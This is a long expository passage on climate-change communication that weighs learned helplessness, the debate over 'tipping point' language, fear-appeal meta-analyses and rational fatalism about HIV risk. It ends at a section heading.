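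William Lamb and colleagues gave doomism a place among other arguments for doing little in *Discourses of climate delay* (2020). By a discourse of delay they mean a way of talking that accepts climate change but justifies inaction or inadequate effort. They sorted twelve of these into four groups:

| Group | What people who use it argue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Someone else should act first | Our country emits only a small share of the total |
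| Push non-transformative solutions | Disruptive change is unnecessary | New technology will solve the problem |
| Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy costs too much | Fuel taxes will hurt the poor |
| Surrender | Nobody can limit climate change | Whatever we do now is too little, too late |

Some people give up because they believe it is physically too late to prevent catastrophe, a view called doomism. Others believe that societies cannot change enough, because people will never abandon their way of life or democracies will never make them. They may still think that, physically, there is plenty of time. A scientist could correct a doomist with facts about ice sheets, but those facts would not persuade someone who doubts that society will change.

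Lamb and colleagues catalogued arguments but did not measure how many listeners each one persuades. They acknowledge that people can use these arguments in good faith, and some arguments start from something true. A biologist who says that most reefs are probably lost delays climate action only if she or her listener concludes that emissions no longer matter.

### Learned helplessness

Learned helplessness may explain how bad news could lead people to give up. It is the failure to try to escape something unpleasant after an experience in which trying made no difference. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier demonstrated it in a 1967 experiment.

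They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the "escape" group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks, which they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. Each "yoked" dog received shocks of matching length in the same harness, but pressing the panel did nothing. A control group received no shocks at this stage. The escape and yoked dogs therefore suffered about the same amount of pain, but only the escape dogs had any control over it.

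A day later, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box divided by a low barrier. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock that the dog could escape by jumping over the barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. Only one control dog and none of the escape dogs failed that often. Many of the helpless dogs ran about at first, then lay down and whined until the shock ended.

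Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned something in the harness, namely that

P(relief | the dog acts) = P(relief | the dog does nothing)

where P(relief | the dog acts) is the probability that the shock ends if the dog responds. They had then carried this expectation over to the box, where it was false. In a second experiment, dogs that had learned to jump the barrier before they received inescapable shocks kept jumping afterwards. An earlier experience of control seemed to protect them. Later, Seligman and colleagues cured helpless dogs by dragging them over the barrier on a leash until they began to jump by themselves.

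In 1974 Donald Hiroto found a milder version of the effect in students, using loud noise instead of shocks. Students who had been unable to stop the noise were later slower to learn that a simple hand movement would stop it.

Almost fifty years after the dog experiment, Maier and Seligman decided that they had got the explanation backwards. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they drew on Maier's research on rats to argue that passivity is the default response to a long unpleasant experience, not something animals learn. Cells in the brainstem produce it by releasing serotonin and inhibiting escape. Animals can learn that they have control. A region at the front of the brain detects control and quiets the brainstem cells. When Maier's group silenced that region with a drug, rats that could stop the shocks became as passive afterwards as rats that could not. When the researchers activated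 it during inescapable shocks, the rats still tried to escape later.

The revision changes the argument a critic of alarm should make. On the old theory, a warning does damage if people learn from it that nothing works. On the new one, long exposure to something frightening would be enough, even without that lesson, unless people also had some experience of making a difference. Taking the word "hopeless" out of a warning might therefore do little good, and a local campaign that wins even something small might do more.

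### Does reading a warning resemble a shock?

This argument depends on a newspaper article about Greenland affecting its reader roughly as a shock affects a dog, but the effects differ in several ways. The article causes no physical pain, and the reader can stop reading at any moment, whereas the yoked dogs had no control over the shocks. Someone who finds climate news unbearable may well avoid it, but that is an escape response, and it does not determine what she does about her heating or her vote.

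Dogs in learned helplessness experiments found out by trying that their efforts were useless. Most readers of climate news have not tried anything comparable. A closer human parallel is an activist who has marched, voted and lobbied for twenty years while global emissions rose. If learned helplessness applies to climate change, it should appear as exhaustion among such activists before it appears among casual readers. Even this parallel is imperfect, because an activist who sees no effect on global emissions may still succeed in a campaign over a local bus route.

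In experiments with dogs that Seligman and Bruce Overmier published in 1967, one session of inescapable shock led to helplessness when the dogs were tested a day later, but not when they were first tested after two days. A single alarming article is therefore unlikely to do lasting harm, but seeing several on a phone every morning might.

But people can be told that they have no control, whereas dogs have to learn it from experience. Around 1970 David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed volunteers to bursts of loud noise and told some of them that they could stop it by pressing a button, though the experimenters would prefer them not to. Hardly anyone pressed it. Afterwards these volunteers persisted longer at insoluble puzzles than those who had heard the same noise without a button. Believing that they could have stopped the noise was enough to make a difference. A message that removed such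 a belief might do similar harm, even if the reader had never tested the belief.

Experiments on learned helplessness showed that uncontrollable experiences can make animals and people more passive soon afterwards. Critics of alarm extend this finding by analogy to people reading about ice sheets, so it makes their case plausible but does not prove it.

### Is "tipping point" too vague a term?

Kopp and colleagues argued against tipping-point warnings in 2025, mostly on grounds other than helplessness. They regard "tipping point" as a term that scientists chose and could drop, and they ask whether it has helped either research or climate policy.

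Gladwell used "tipping point" for changes that are both self-sustaining and abrupt. Kopp and colleagues point out that changes in the climate often have only one of these properties. The loss of an ice sheet, for example, can sustain itself but take many human lifetimes. Researchers have also applied the phrase to migration, food waste and electric cars. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, used it in December 2023 when he warned that pressure against fossil fuels could "reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences", an outcome many climate campaigners would have welcomed.

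Their more technical objection concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. If a certain amount of warming tipped it, two runs of a climate model with identical greenhouse gases should either both tip or both stay stable. But in at least some models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another. In that case, no level of greenhouse gases cleanly separates collapse from survival, so the problem is not simply that scientists have failed to locate the threshold.

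Tipping researchers have an answer to this. Abrams and colleagues, who include Lenton, recognise a kind of tipping in which random fluctuations push a system from one stable state into another. They also agree that a single number can mislead. The Amazon might survive the loss of half its trees in one climate but collapse after losing a fifth in another, so they describe its threshold as a surface across all possible combinations of conditions. This makes the concept more accurate but harder to use in a headline. They do not always follow this approach themselves, and when they compare tipping systems, they give the Atlantic circulation a single threshold of about 4 °C.

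Börner and Dijkstra concede more, fearing that research on tipping could fade as catastrophe theory did. That branch of mathematics became fashionable in the 1970s and then declined, arguably because people applied it loosely and struggled to test it. They propose defining tipping as an event, without reference to a threshold. Researchers would first model how a system would behave if it responded in proportion to what drives it. Under this definition, the system has tipped if it departs lastingly from that model and a self-amplifying feedback explains the departure.

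Their test can be applied to real data, but it is of little use for warnings because their definition requires the new state to last at least as long as the transition did. If the Atlantic circulation took 50 years to collapse, oceanographers relying on measurements alone could not confirm that it had tipped until about 50 years after the collapse ended.

Lenton replied more bluntly, telling Grist that "tipping points are real" and that the critics' paper could leave readers thinking they do not exist. He also said the critics had misrepresented his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term. A hasty reader might get that impression, but Kopp and colleagues call the collapse of the Atlantic circulation gravely concerning and want scientists to keep studying it. Their charge of vagueness is the stronger argument where public use of the term is concerned, but the replies have answered much of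 it for scientific use.

### Does urgency lead to action?

Kopp and colleagues accept that frightening news attracts attention, especially online, but doubt that it leads to much else. People tend to prepare for threats that seem certain, close and soon, while the tipping of an ice sheet is uncertain, remote and slow. Political scientists find that democracies often change policy after a "focusing event", a visible crisis that gives people who already have a remedy the chance to get it adopted. Kopp's example in Grist was Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012 and led the city to spend heavily on adaptation. By contrast, he said, nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing.

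That describes governments well, and it is also what worried Hansen about slow-moving systems such as ice sheets. Kopp and colleagues suggest that a coastal flood can make it possible to adopt measures against faster sea-level rise. This is true of sea walls, but they don't stop Antarctica from losing ice. Mitigation requires persuading voters before the damage arrives, and the critics do not explain how floods alone would do that.

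The critics acknowledge that their evidence on tipping points in particular is thin. A survey found that the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubt that society could respond to them effectively. That fits the critics' case, but people may also have been doubtful because they had heard too little about tipping points to have formed a view of the remedies. The critics also mention an experiment with a less clear result, one of several that have since tested messages about tipping points directly.

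Lenton's evidence is weaker still. He says that in his experience the phrase helps people understand the risks. But people can understand a risk without acting on it, and those who come to hear a climate scientist speak are probably more interested in climate change than most.

Tipping researchers have a better reply, which is that they now present possible responses alongside their warnings. Global Tipping Points says that local measures to protect reefs and the Amazon can give communities "some agency" over their ecosystems. Lenton and others also write about "positive tipping points", such as the point at which electric cars become so cheap and common that their spread sustains itself. Kopp and colleagues dislike the pairing because they see no reason why a self-amplifying change in the climate should call for a self-amplifying change in society. But the pairing can answer fatalism without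 such a reason, as long as it gives people something that works.

### Are uncertain thresholds poor targets?

Kopp and colleagues think the real thresholds for tipping points are too uncertain to justify emergency measures or to help a government decide where to limit warming. If scientists knew that the great ice sheets would collapse above exactly 1.50 °C of warming, they argue, it might be worth almost any effort to stop at 1.49 °C, perhaps even spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

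They test whether a tipping point is useful in policy by asking what people would do if, and only if, they knew it was about to be crossed. Rapid ice loss meets this test, since some coastal planners already allow for it. For most other tipping elements, the only possible responses besides faster emissions cuts are attempts to engineer the climate or the ice.

Abrams and colleagues reply that most decisions involve imprecision, "yet we still act". They see uncertainty about where a threshold lies as a reason to start earlier. The 2023 Global Tipping Points report, quoted in Scientific American (2024), likewise says that "we know enough" to see that the threat demands an urgent response.

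The two sides are closer here than they sound, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose West Antarctica's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 °C and 3 °C. The chance that warming of T degrees has crossed it is then

P(crossed) = (T − 1) / 2

The chance of crossing the tipping point is 25% at 1.5 °C and 30% at 1.6 °C, and it rises by five percentage points with each further tenth of a degree. Because the threshold's location is uncertain, the estimated risk rises steadily instead of jumping at one temperature. Tipping researchers can cite this as a reason for caution at every temperature, and Kopp and colleagues can point out that no particular temperature stands out as a target. Neither point supports stopping emissions cuts once warming reaches 1.6 °C.

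Many people treat 1.5 °C as a tipping point. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys in which even participants in the 2017 climate negotiations commonly confused tipping points with the temperature limits that governments had agreed. In *Scientists Question the Use of "Tipping Point" Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions* (Golugula 2024), Elisabeth Gilmore, a critic of the metaphor, said that many in the media and the public seem to regard 1.5 °C as the point after which mitigation "is not worth undertaking". *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?*, a post on the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters blog, describes the reasoning as "once we reach the tipping points, we are doomed anyway", and asks whether talk of overshoot might discourage people in the same way.

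Some critics respond by denying that the climate has a tipping point. *There Is No Climate Tipping Point*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that promotes technological solutions, argues that "humanity will always have chief agency over the climate". That is a reasonable claim about global temperature, which still depends mainly on human emissions, but it would be little comfort to a village that relies on a dying reef.

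### What the critics have shown and what they predict

Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that much of their case is untested. They have documented the many meanings of "tipping point" and the confusion between physical thresholds and political targets, and they think this is reason enough to change the language. But they only hypothesize that tipping-point warnings promote fear and doomism, and that scientists will lose credibility if the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing obvious happens. Their suggested replacement, "potential surprises", is also untested and might fail to interest anyone.

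The older critics were also making predictions. *Nature*'s editors, Hulme and Mann all expected warnings to make some people give up, and O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found people who said they felt helpless. None of them compared what people did after hearing a warning with what similar people did without one. Researchers have since made that comparison, including in a trial that covered 63 countries. The prediction about credibility could not be tested until the climate warmed further, but warming is now so close to 1.5 °C that a test will soon be possible.

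## The case that fear works only when people see something they can do

Psychologists were testing frightening health messages decades before anyone warned the public about climate tipping points, and their early results were hard to reconcile. In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on tooth decay, and the students who saw the most gruesome pictures changed their habits least. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, and some also received a map of the campus health centre and help planning a visit. About 28% of those given this help went for a vaccination, compared with 3% of the others, regardless of how frightening their booklet was. Malcolm Gladwell, who retells the experiment in *The Tipping Point*, remarks that the students must already have known where the health centre was.

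Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, offered an explanation for such results in 1992. Her extended parallel process model builds on Leventhal's idea that a warning leaves people with two problems, the danger and their own fear, and that they can deal with one without dealing with the other. According to Witte, someone who receives a warning goes through these steps:

1. She judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to strike her. If the threat seems trivial, she loses interest and never considers the advice.
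2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid, and her fear makes her consider the recommended response. She judges whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If she is confident of both, she controls the danger by following the advice.
4. If she doubts either, she controls her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that whoever sent the warning is trying to manipulate her.

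Witte put the switch between the last two outcomes at the point where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. She and her colleagues later turned this into a questionnaire score, with threat (T) and efficacy (E) on the same scale:

D = E − T

Among people who take the threat seriously, a positive D (efficacy minus threat, or E − T) predicts that they will act, and a negative D predicts that they will become defensive. If efficacy stays the same, more alarm therefore gives people a reason to act only until T exceeds E, after which it gives them a reason to stop listening.

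Suppose a health agency writes to a homeowner about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. The usual remedy is a fan that draws the gas out from under the floor.

| | High efficacy: she thinks fans work and can afford one | Low efficacy: she thinks fans are useless or cannot afford one |
|---|---|---|
| High threat: the letter reports a dangerous level in her own house | She has a fan fitted | She puts the letter in a drawer and tells her husband that the agency exaggerates |
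| Low threat: the letter reports a slightly raised level in another county | She throws the letter away, although she could easily deal with radon | She throws the letter away without wondering whether fans work |

If the agency counts only fans, three of the four cases look the same. An outline of the model from The Communication Initiative warns campaign planners that people who never felt threatened and people who are controlling their fear can both seem not to have responded. A more alarming letter might rouse the unworried homeowner who could afford a fan, but it would make the frightened one more defensive. The frightened homeowner needs a grant, or evidence that fans work.

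A single message can make people give up in this way if they already doubt the remedy, whereas learned helplessness requires a history of failure. The model also suggests why both sides of the debate over climate alarm can point to real cases. The school strikers had something they could do about the danger, while people who read in the newspaper that famine was "inevitable" did not.

Researchers have seen people control their fear in this way. *Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which smokers read one of two booklets with the same information but different pictures. Those who saw a gangrenous foot and a cancer cut from a jaw rated their own risk of disease lower than those who saw milder pictures. ten Hoor and colleagues asked 93 students to guess how such experiments had turned out, and the students expected the gruesome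 pictures to raise people's sense of risk. The students were then told the real results and given an explanation, but a week later they made much the same mistake about a booklet on a different habit. If campaigners' intuitions are no better, their confidence that fear works is poor evidence that it does. But the smoking experiment measured beliefs, and people who play down a risk on a questionnaire may still smoke less afterwards.

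### How much difference fear makes

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. For experiments on warnings, researchers usually express each result as an effect size, d:

d = (average score with the warning − average score without it) / spread of scores within the groups

If d is 0.3, a randomly chosen person who received the warning will score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time. If d is 0.7, the figure is 69%.

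Witte and Mike Allen tested her model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which combined about a hundred studies. They found that strong fear appeals persuade more than weak ones. As the model predicts, strong fear changed behaviour most when paired with a high-efficacy message and made people most defensive when paired with a low-efficacy one.

In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argued that earlier meta-analyses had included too many unsuitable studies. One of them explained on the blog Sciencer (2016) that a study can show whether fear is effective only if it also strengthens people's confidence that they can eliminate the threat. They therefore included only the six experimental studies that tested all four combinations of high or low threat and high or low efficacy, and then measured what people did.

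Two years later, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues) included any experiment with a message designed to frighten people, a comparison group that received a less frightening message or none, and a measure of attitudes, intentions or behaviour. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) started with the same studies and added newer ones, but dropped those that measured only attitudes. It also recorded whether each message encouraged people about the response, cast doubt on it, or didn't address efficacy.

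| Meta-analysis | Outcomes it covers | Size | Main results (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | About 100 studies | Effect on behaviour of statements about response efficacy 0.26, about self-efficacy 0.25 |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour only | 6 studies | Effect of threat when efficacy is high 0.31; effect of efficacy when threat is high 0.71 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Effect of fear appeals 0.29; with an efficacy statement 0.43, without one 0.21 |
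| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions, behaviour | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Effect of fear appeals 0.31; with encouraging response-efficacy information 0.35, without any 0.18 |

The two largest meta-analyses agree closely on the average effect, but they are not independent, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both and they share many studies. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), she called the change that fear produces "significant though small", but also said that a fear appeal more than doubles the probability of change. The average effect is too small to support a doubling, since a d of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a response by about 1.7 under the meta-analysis's conversion formula. If 20% of people would have acted without the warning, about 30% would act with it.

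Beyond a moderate level, more fear seems to add nothing. In the 21 samples that compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average difference of −0.05, which could easily be due to chance. A campaigner who has described a serious danger will therefore probably gain nothing by making it sound apocalyptic. Some people may even become less persuaded, which the average would not show. Bigsby and Albarracín mention newer studies that compared the same person's responses at different levels of fear and found that persuasion first rose with fear and then fell. This pattern is consistent with each person having their own switching point.

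Witte's model requires people to believe both that a response would work and that they are able to carry it out (self-efficacy), but Bigsby and Albarracín found that only encouraging information about whether the response works made fear appeals more effective. Messages that told people they could carry it out did no better than messages that left this out (effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.31). The result is tentative, because only one of the 84 manuscripts they used had varied self-efficacy separately. If it is correct, tipping-point warnings have a particular problem, because they are most likely to weaken the belief that matters most, that the response would work.

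### Do warnings backfire when people see no way out?

Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. In their six studies, threat had a reliable effect only when efficacy was high. When efficacy was low, threat seemed to make behaviour worse, a result that ten Hoor and colleagues describe as "negative and almost significant". Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive effect, and concluded that no circumstances had been identified in which fear appeals backfire. The two groups therefore disagree about whether failing to mention a remedy only makes a campaign less effective or may also do harm.

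Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as low efficacy. Peters and colleagues used experiments that had deliberately made some people more confident than others. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, not whether its readers felt able to respond. For example, a leaflet about car crashes doesn't need to explain that seat belts work, because nearly every reader already believes it.

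Suppose a message without an efficacy statement reaches an audience in which 70% are already confident about the remedy. Suppose also that fear has an effect of 0.4 on these people and −0.2 on the rest, for whom the message backfires. The average is then

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.22

which is almost exactly what Tannenbaum and colleagues found for such messages. These proportions are invented, but they show that a positive average does not rule out harm to a sizeable minority.

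The results of the individual experiments were certainly far from uniform. Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute about 85% of the variation between samples to real differences, with chance accounting for the rest. If all the samples were about equally precise, one can estimate the spread of the true effects, τ, from the number of samples (k), the standard error of the average (SE) and that percentage (I²):

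τ² ≈ k × SE² × I² = 248 × 0.033² × 0.85 ≈ 0.23

The spread is then about 0.48. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.29, roughly a quarter of them are below zero. This estimate is rough, and negative effects would be much rarer if only 23% of the variation reflected real differences, as Bigsby and Albarracín estimate for their overlapping set. But Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for types of message, behaviour and audience in which the average effect was reliably negative, and they could have found none even if some individual campaigns did harm.

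Several of the experiments they list seem to fit Witte's model. When Smalec and Klingle told people that seeking help for bulimia would be easy, a frightening message had an effect of 1.40, but when they said it would be difficult, the effect was −0.60. Each result comes from only 22 people. Wong and Cappella had more than 270 smokers in each group, and found an effect of 0.81 on intentions with high efficacy and none with low efficacy. But an experiment by Wurtele and Maddux contradicts the model, because a frightening message with no efficacy information had an effect of 1.42, while one that assured people of their ability had an effect of −0.11.

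The choice of outcome explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Tannenbaum and colleagues got consistent results whether they combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour or analysed them separately. This suggests that including attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour, did not make fear appeals look more useful than they are. A greater problem is that researchers seldom measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles, most published after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Fear appeals usually improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study recorded whether people were vaccinated, and the frightening version made no difference to vaccination. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments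 and found that road-safety messages frightened people a great deal but had no reliable effect on how they drove in laboratory tests.

Six studies are also very few to support a claim of harm, particularly when the harmful effect could be due to chance. Bigsby and Albarracín have more direct evidence. In 17 comparisons, the frightening message didn't just omit encouragement but cast doubt on the remedy, for example by warning that people can get HIV even when they use a condom. These messages should be the most likely to backfire, yet their average effect was still positive, at 0.23. In eight comparisons, the message described the response as both ineffective and difficult, and the average effect was 0.17. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that researchers may write their frightening messages more persuasively than their comparison messages, which would raise all of these figures.

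Laboratory experiments may also miss some of the people who control their fear by turning away. A volunteer usually reads to the end of a leaflet because the researcher asked her to, but at home she could put it down after the first picture. Most of the experiments in these meta-analyses were not designed to measure this kind of avoidance.

The two sides nearly agree on how much efficacy information helps. Bigsby and Albarracín looked separately at 19 comparisons from experiments that varied the efficacy information within frightening messages, and found that encouraging information had an effect of 0.79. That is close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found, and more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals themselves. There is good evidence that fear works better when people see something they can do, but the evidence does not establish that it works only then.

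### The argument over cigarette packets

The same people had the same dispute again in 2018, over gruesome pictures on cigarette packets. Kok, Peters and colleagues, in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, argued that the evidence does not support fear appeals, because a sound test must compare threatening and non-threatening messages at high and low efficacy and then measure behaviour. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, replied that researchers had measured smokers' behaviour and found that it changed.

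Their best evidence is a trial they published with others in 2016. For four weeks, research staff put either picture warnings or the standard American text warnings on the cigarette packets of more than 2,000 smokers. Forty per cent of the smokers with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. The difference is small, but governments can put a picture on every packet in a country at very little cost.

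Many smokers doubt that they can quit, which makes them a hard test for Witte's model, yet on average the pictures did not backfire. But the trial did not vary efficacy, so we cannot tell whether the smokers who felt unable to quit became more defensive while others improved. The trial also did not isolate fear, since the pictures may also have worked by disgusting people or being hard to ignore. Brewer and colleagues agreed that the warnings would probably work even better alongside a message about smokers' ability to quit.

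Health organisations also disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

### From personal to collective dangers

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined were about health. After adjustment for differences in efficacy information, the effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.06 in the 11 comparisons about the environment and society. It was almost as weak for driving (0.13) and dental hygiene (0.10), where the danger is mostly personal, so the fact that people share environmental and social dangers may not explain the low figure. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also included attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 in 13 samples on such topics. There are too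 few environmental studies to tell whether fear works less well for shared dangers.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a difference. A woman who has a radon fan fitted lowers the risk to her own lungs, whatever her neighbours do. If she replaces her gas boiler with a heat pump, the effect on the climate depends mostly on whether millions of others also cut their emissions. Her confidence that emissions cuts will prevent a certain harm is then the product of two judgements:

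P(harm prevented) = P(enough others act) × P(harm prevented, if enough act)

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the world could save most of Greenland's ice by cutting emissions quickly, but sees only a 10% chance that it will make those cuts. Multiplying the two gives her a 9% chance that the ice will be saved this way. A campaign that teaches her more about wind turbines and heat pumps could make her certain that fast cuts would work, but that would raise the 9% only to 10%. News that other countries are cutting their emissions faster than she thought could have a much larger effect. If it raised her estimate of the chance of fast cuts from 10% to 40%, the 9% would rise to 36%.

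This calculation leaves out what her own heat pump contributes, but it shows why the usual advice to "include efficacy" is harder to follow for climate change. The designer of a health campaign can often say truthfully that the response works, while a climate campaigner can say truthfully that it would work if enough people took part, but has to persuade the audience that enough people will. Witte's model includes only two kinds of efficacy, and neither is the collective efficacy that a climate campaign depends on.

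Adaptation is closer to the cases health psychologists have studied. Shutters cool a bedroom even if none of the neighbours buy them, so a frightening heatwave forecast with advice about shutters resembles the letter about radon. Vaccines against infectious diseases are in between, because they protect other people as well as the person vaccinated. Evidence from health campaigns should therefore apply better to warnings about floods and heat than to warnings meant to persuade people to cut their emissions.

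Tipping-point warnings also differ from health warnings because the loss of an ice sheet is severe but seems remote to most readers. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.23 for messages that stressed only how severe a danger was, compared with 0.39 for messages that also stressed the audience's own risk. When they looked only at behaviour, they could not rule out that messages stressing severity alone had no effect. This favours warning readers about heat in their own city over warning them about Greenland, provided the local danger is real.

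They also found that fear appeals have about twice the effect on one-time actions (0.43) as on repeated ones (0.21). If the same is true of climate messages, a frightening one would do more to get people to insulate a loft or switch to a green electricity tariff than to give up meat. But they were comparing different studies, and the campaigns for one-time actions may have differed in other ways.

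### Tests with climate messages

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer came close to testing the model in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They gave each of 97 Berkeley students one of two versions of an article about global warming. Both began with the same facts, but one ended with the disasters to come and the other with possible solutions. Students who read about solutions became less sceptical about global warming. Among those who read about disasters, the students who believed most firmly that the world is fair became more sceptical, while the others became less so.

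The increased scepticism looks like the denial Witte would predict when threat is high and efficacy is low. Feinberg and Willer instead proposed that a catastrophe striking innocent children contradicts the belief in a just world, so people who hold that belief reject the news. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because the hopeful ending both offered a remedy and made the future seem less unjust. It was also small, and the students reported their beliefs, not their actions.

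Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum, who led the 2015 meta-analysis, came closer to measuring behaviour. In *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (2017), they had people read about climate change and then told them either that individual actions such as turning down the heating make a difference or that they do not. People told that their actions made no difference intended to save less energy. In a further experiment, people given this message reported using more energy over the following week. They also saw saving energy as less of a moral matter, which seemed to explain much of the change. Witte's model does not cover this process, because someone who stops feeling obliged to turn down the thermostat need not be managing any fear.

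That is good evidence that doubts about efficacy reduce mitigation, although self-reported energy use is less reliable than meter readings. But everyone in the experiments read about the same threat, so the results cannot show whether the discouraged group would have done even less if climate change had sounded more dangerous. To test that, researchers would have to vary both threat and efficacy, as Peters and colleagues require in health research.

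Other researchers have tried to strengthen collective efficacy. In experiments in Germany and Australia, Philipp Jugert and colleagues described a group's joint efforts as either effective or ineffective. They concluded in a 2016 paper that collective efficacy increases environmental intentions "through increasing self-efficacy". People who believed that their group could make a difference also felt more capable themselves, and this made them more willing to act. For climate change, then, collective efficacy, which Witte left out, may influence self-efficacy, which she included. The finding is about intentions, which people may not have carried out.

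Most people who receive climate warnings get them from the news, where nobody has made sure that the threat comes with a response. Sol Hart and Lauren Feldman examined 440 American network television broadcasts about climate change from 2005 to 2011 for *Threat Without Efficacy?* (2014). Most discussed either the effects of climate change or what people could do about it, and few discussed both. A viewer who saw only one report might easily have learned about melting ice without hearing of anything that would slow it. According to Witte's model, this kind of message is the most likely to make her defensive.

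A viewer who hears about the response may still doubt it. In Witte's model, people who see no effective response manage their fear through denial or avoidance. But someone can also calmly weigh her chances of preventing the harm and decide that the effort is no longer worth it. Economists call this rational fatalism, and more reassurance about remedies will change her mind only if it gives her a reason to revise her estimate.

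## When giving up is a reasonable answer to bad news

Some men in rural Malawi doubted that protecting themselves from HIV was worth the effort. Kaler and Watkins (2010), in *Asking God about the Date You Will Die*, describe two reasons. One was that God or destiny had already settled who would die of AIDS. The other was that a man who had taken risks for years might already have the virus, so changing his habits would come too late to help him.

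The first reason is ordinary fatalism. The second is an inference from beliefs about how easily HIV spreads, which a man with those beliefs could draw without reasoning badly. Economists have worked out when the inference is correct.

### How a greater danger can leave less to gain from care

Suppose that each unprotected sex act infects a woman with probability p. Suppose also that n such acts have already happened or will happen whatever she decides now, and that each carries a separate risk. One more act changes her fate only if she escapes infection in all n of the others and this one infects her. The risk it adds is therefore

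added risk = p(1 − p)ⁿ

As p rises, each act becomes more dangerous, but it also becomes less likely that she has any health left to protect. To find where the second effect takes over, differentiate with respect to p and set the result to zero:

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 − (n + 1)p] = 0, so p = 1/(n + 1)

With n = 20, the added risk peaks when p is 1/21, or a little under 5%.

| Risk per act (p) | Chance that the 20 certain acts infect her | Risk added by one more act |
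|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 64% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 50% | over 99.999% | 0.00005% |

If she learns that the risk per act is 5% when she had thought it was 0.1%, avoiding one act lowers her overall risk about 18 times as much as she had thought. If she then learns that the risk per act is 50%, avoiding one act lowers her overall risk by only about one in two million, so she has almost nothing to gain from being careful even though the danger is greater. She still accepts the danger and thinks about it, whereas Witte's model would predict that someone who sees no way out would deny it or stop thinking about it.

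O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001), in *Some Issues from Behavioral Economics*, used a model of this kind to study teenagers. A teenager who never has unprotected sex has n = 0, so the added risk is p, and worse news can only make her more careful. Fatalism tempts people who will take some risk anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin also point out that frightening news about the safer of two habits can push people towards the more dangerous one. For example, a young couple who learn that condoms sometimes fail to prevent pregnancy may stop using them.

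The acts counted in n can be in the future, since a condom may break or a woman may be unable to refuse her husband. People who distrust their own self-control have a similar problem, because someone who expects to give in next month has less reason to resist tonight. A negative HIV test would not remove these people's fatalism, because it doesn't rule out future exposures.

The argument works only for certain kinds of harm. In an early version of *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, the economist Jason Kerwin (2018) gives three conditions: people see the harm as all-or-nothing, they see it as irreversible, and they cannot be sure whether they have already incurred it or will escape it later. O'Donoghue and Rabin call the all-or-nothing condition central to their results. Sunburn doesn't meet that condition, because someone who has already burned her shoulders will burn them worse if she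 stays in the sun for another hour, so she should still get out of it.

People can reason this way without knowing the formula. Kerwin shows that any sensible method of adding up risks has to stop at 100%, so a further act can add very little risk near that limit. Many earlier economists had multiplied the risk of one act by the number of acts. That approximation gives a 200% chance of infection for 20 acts at 10% each, and it implies that greater danger always makes people more careful.

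### Telling Malawians that HIV spreads less easily than they think

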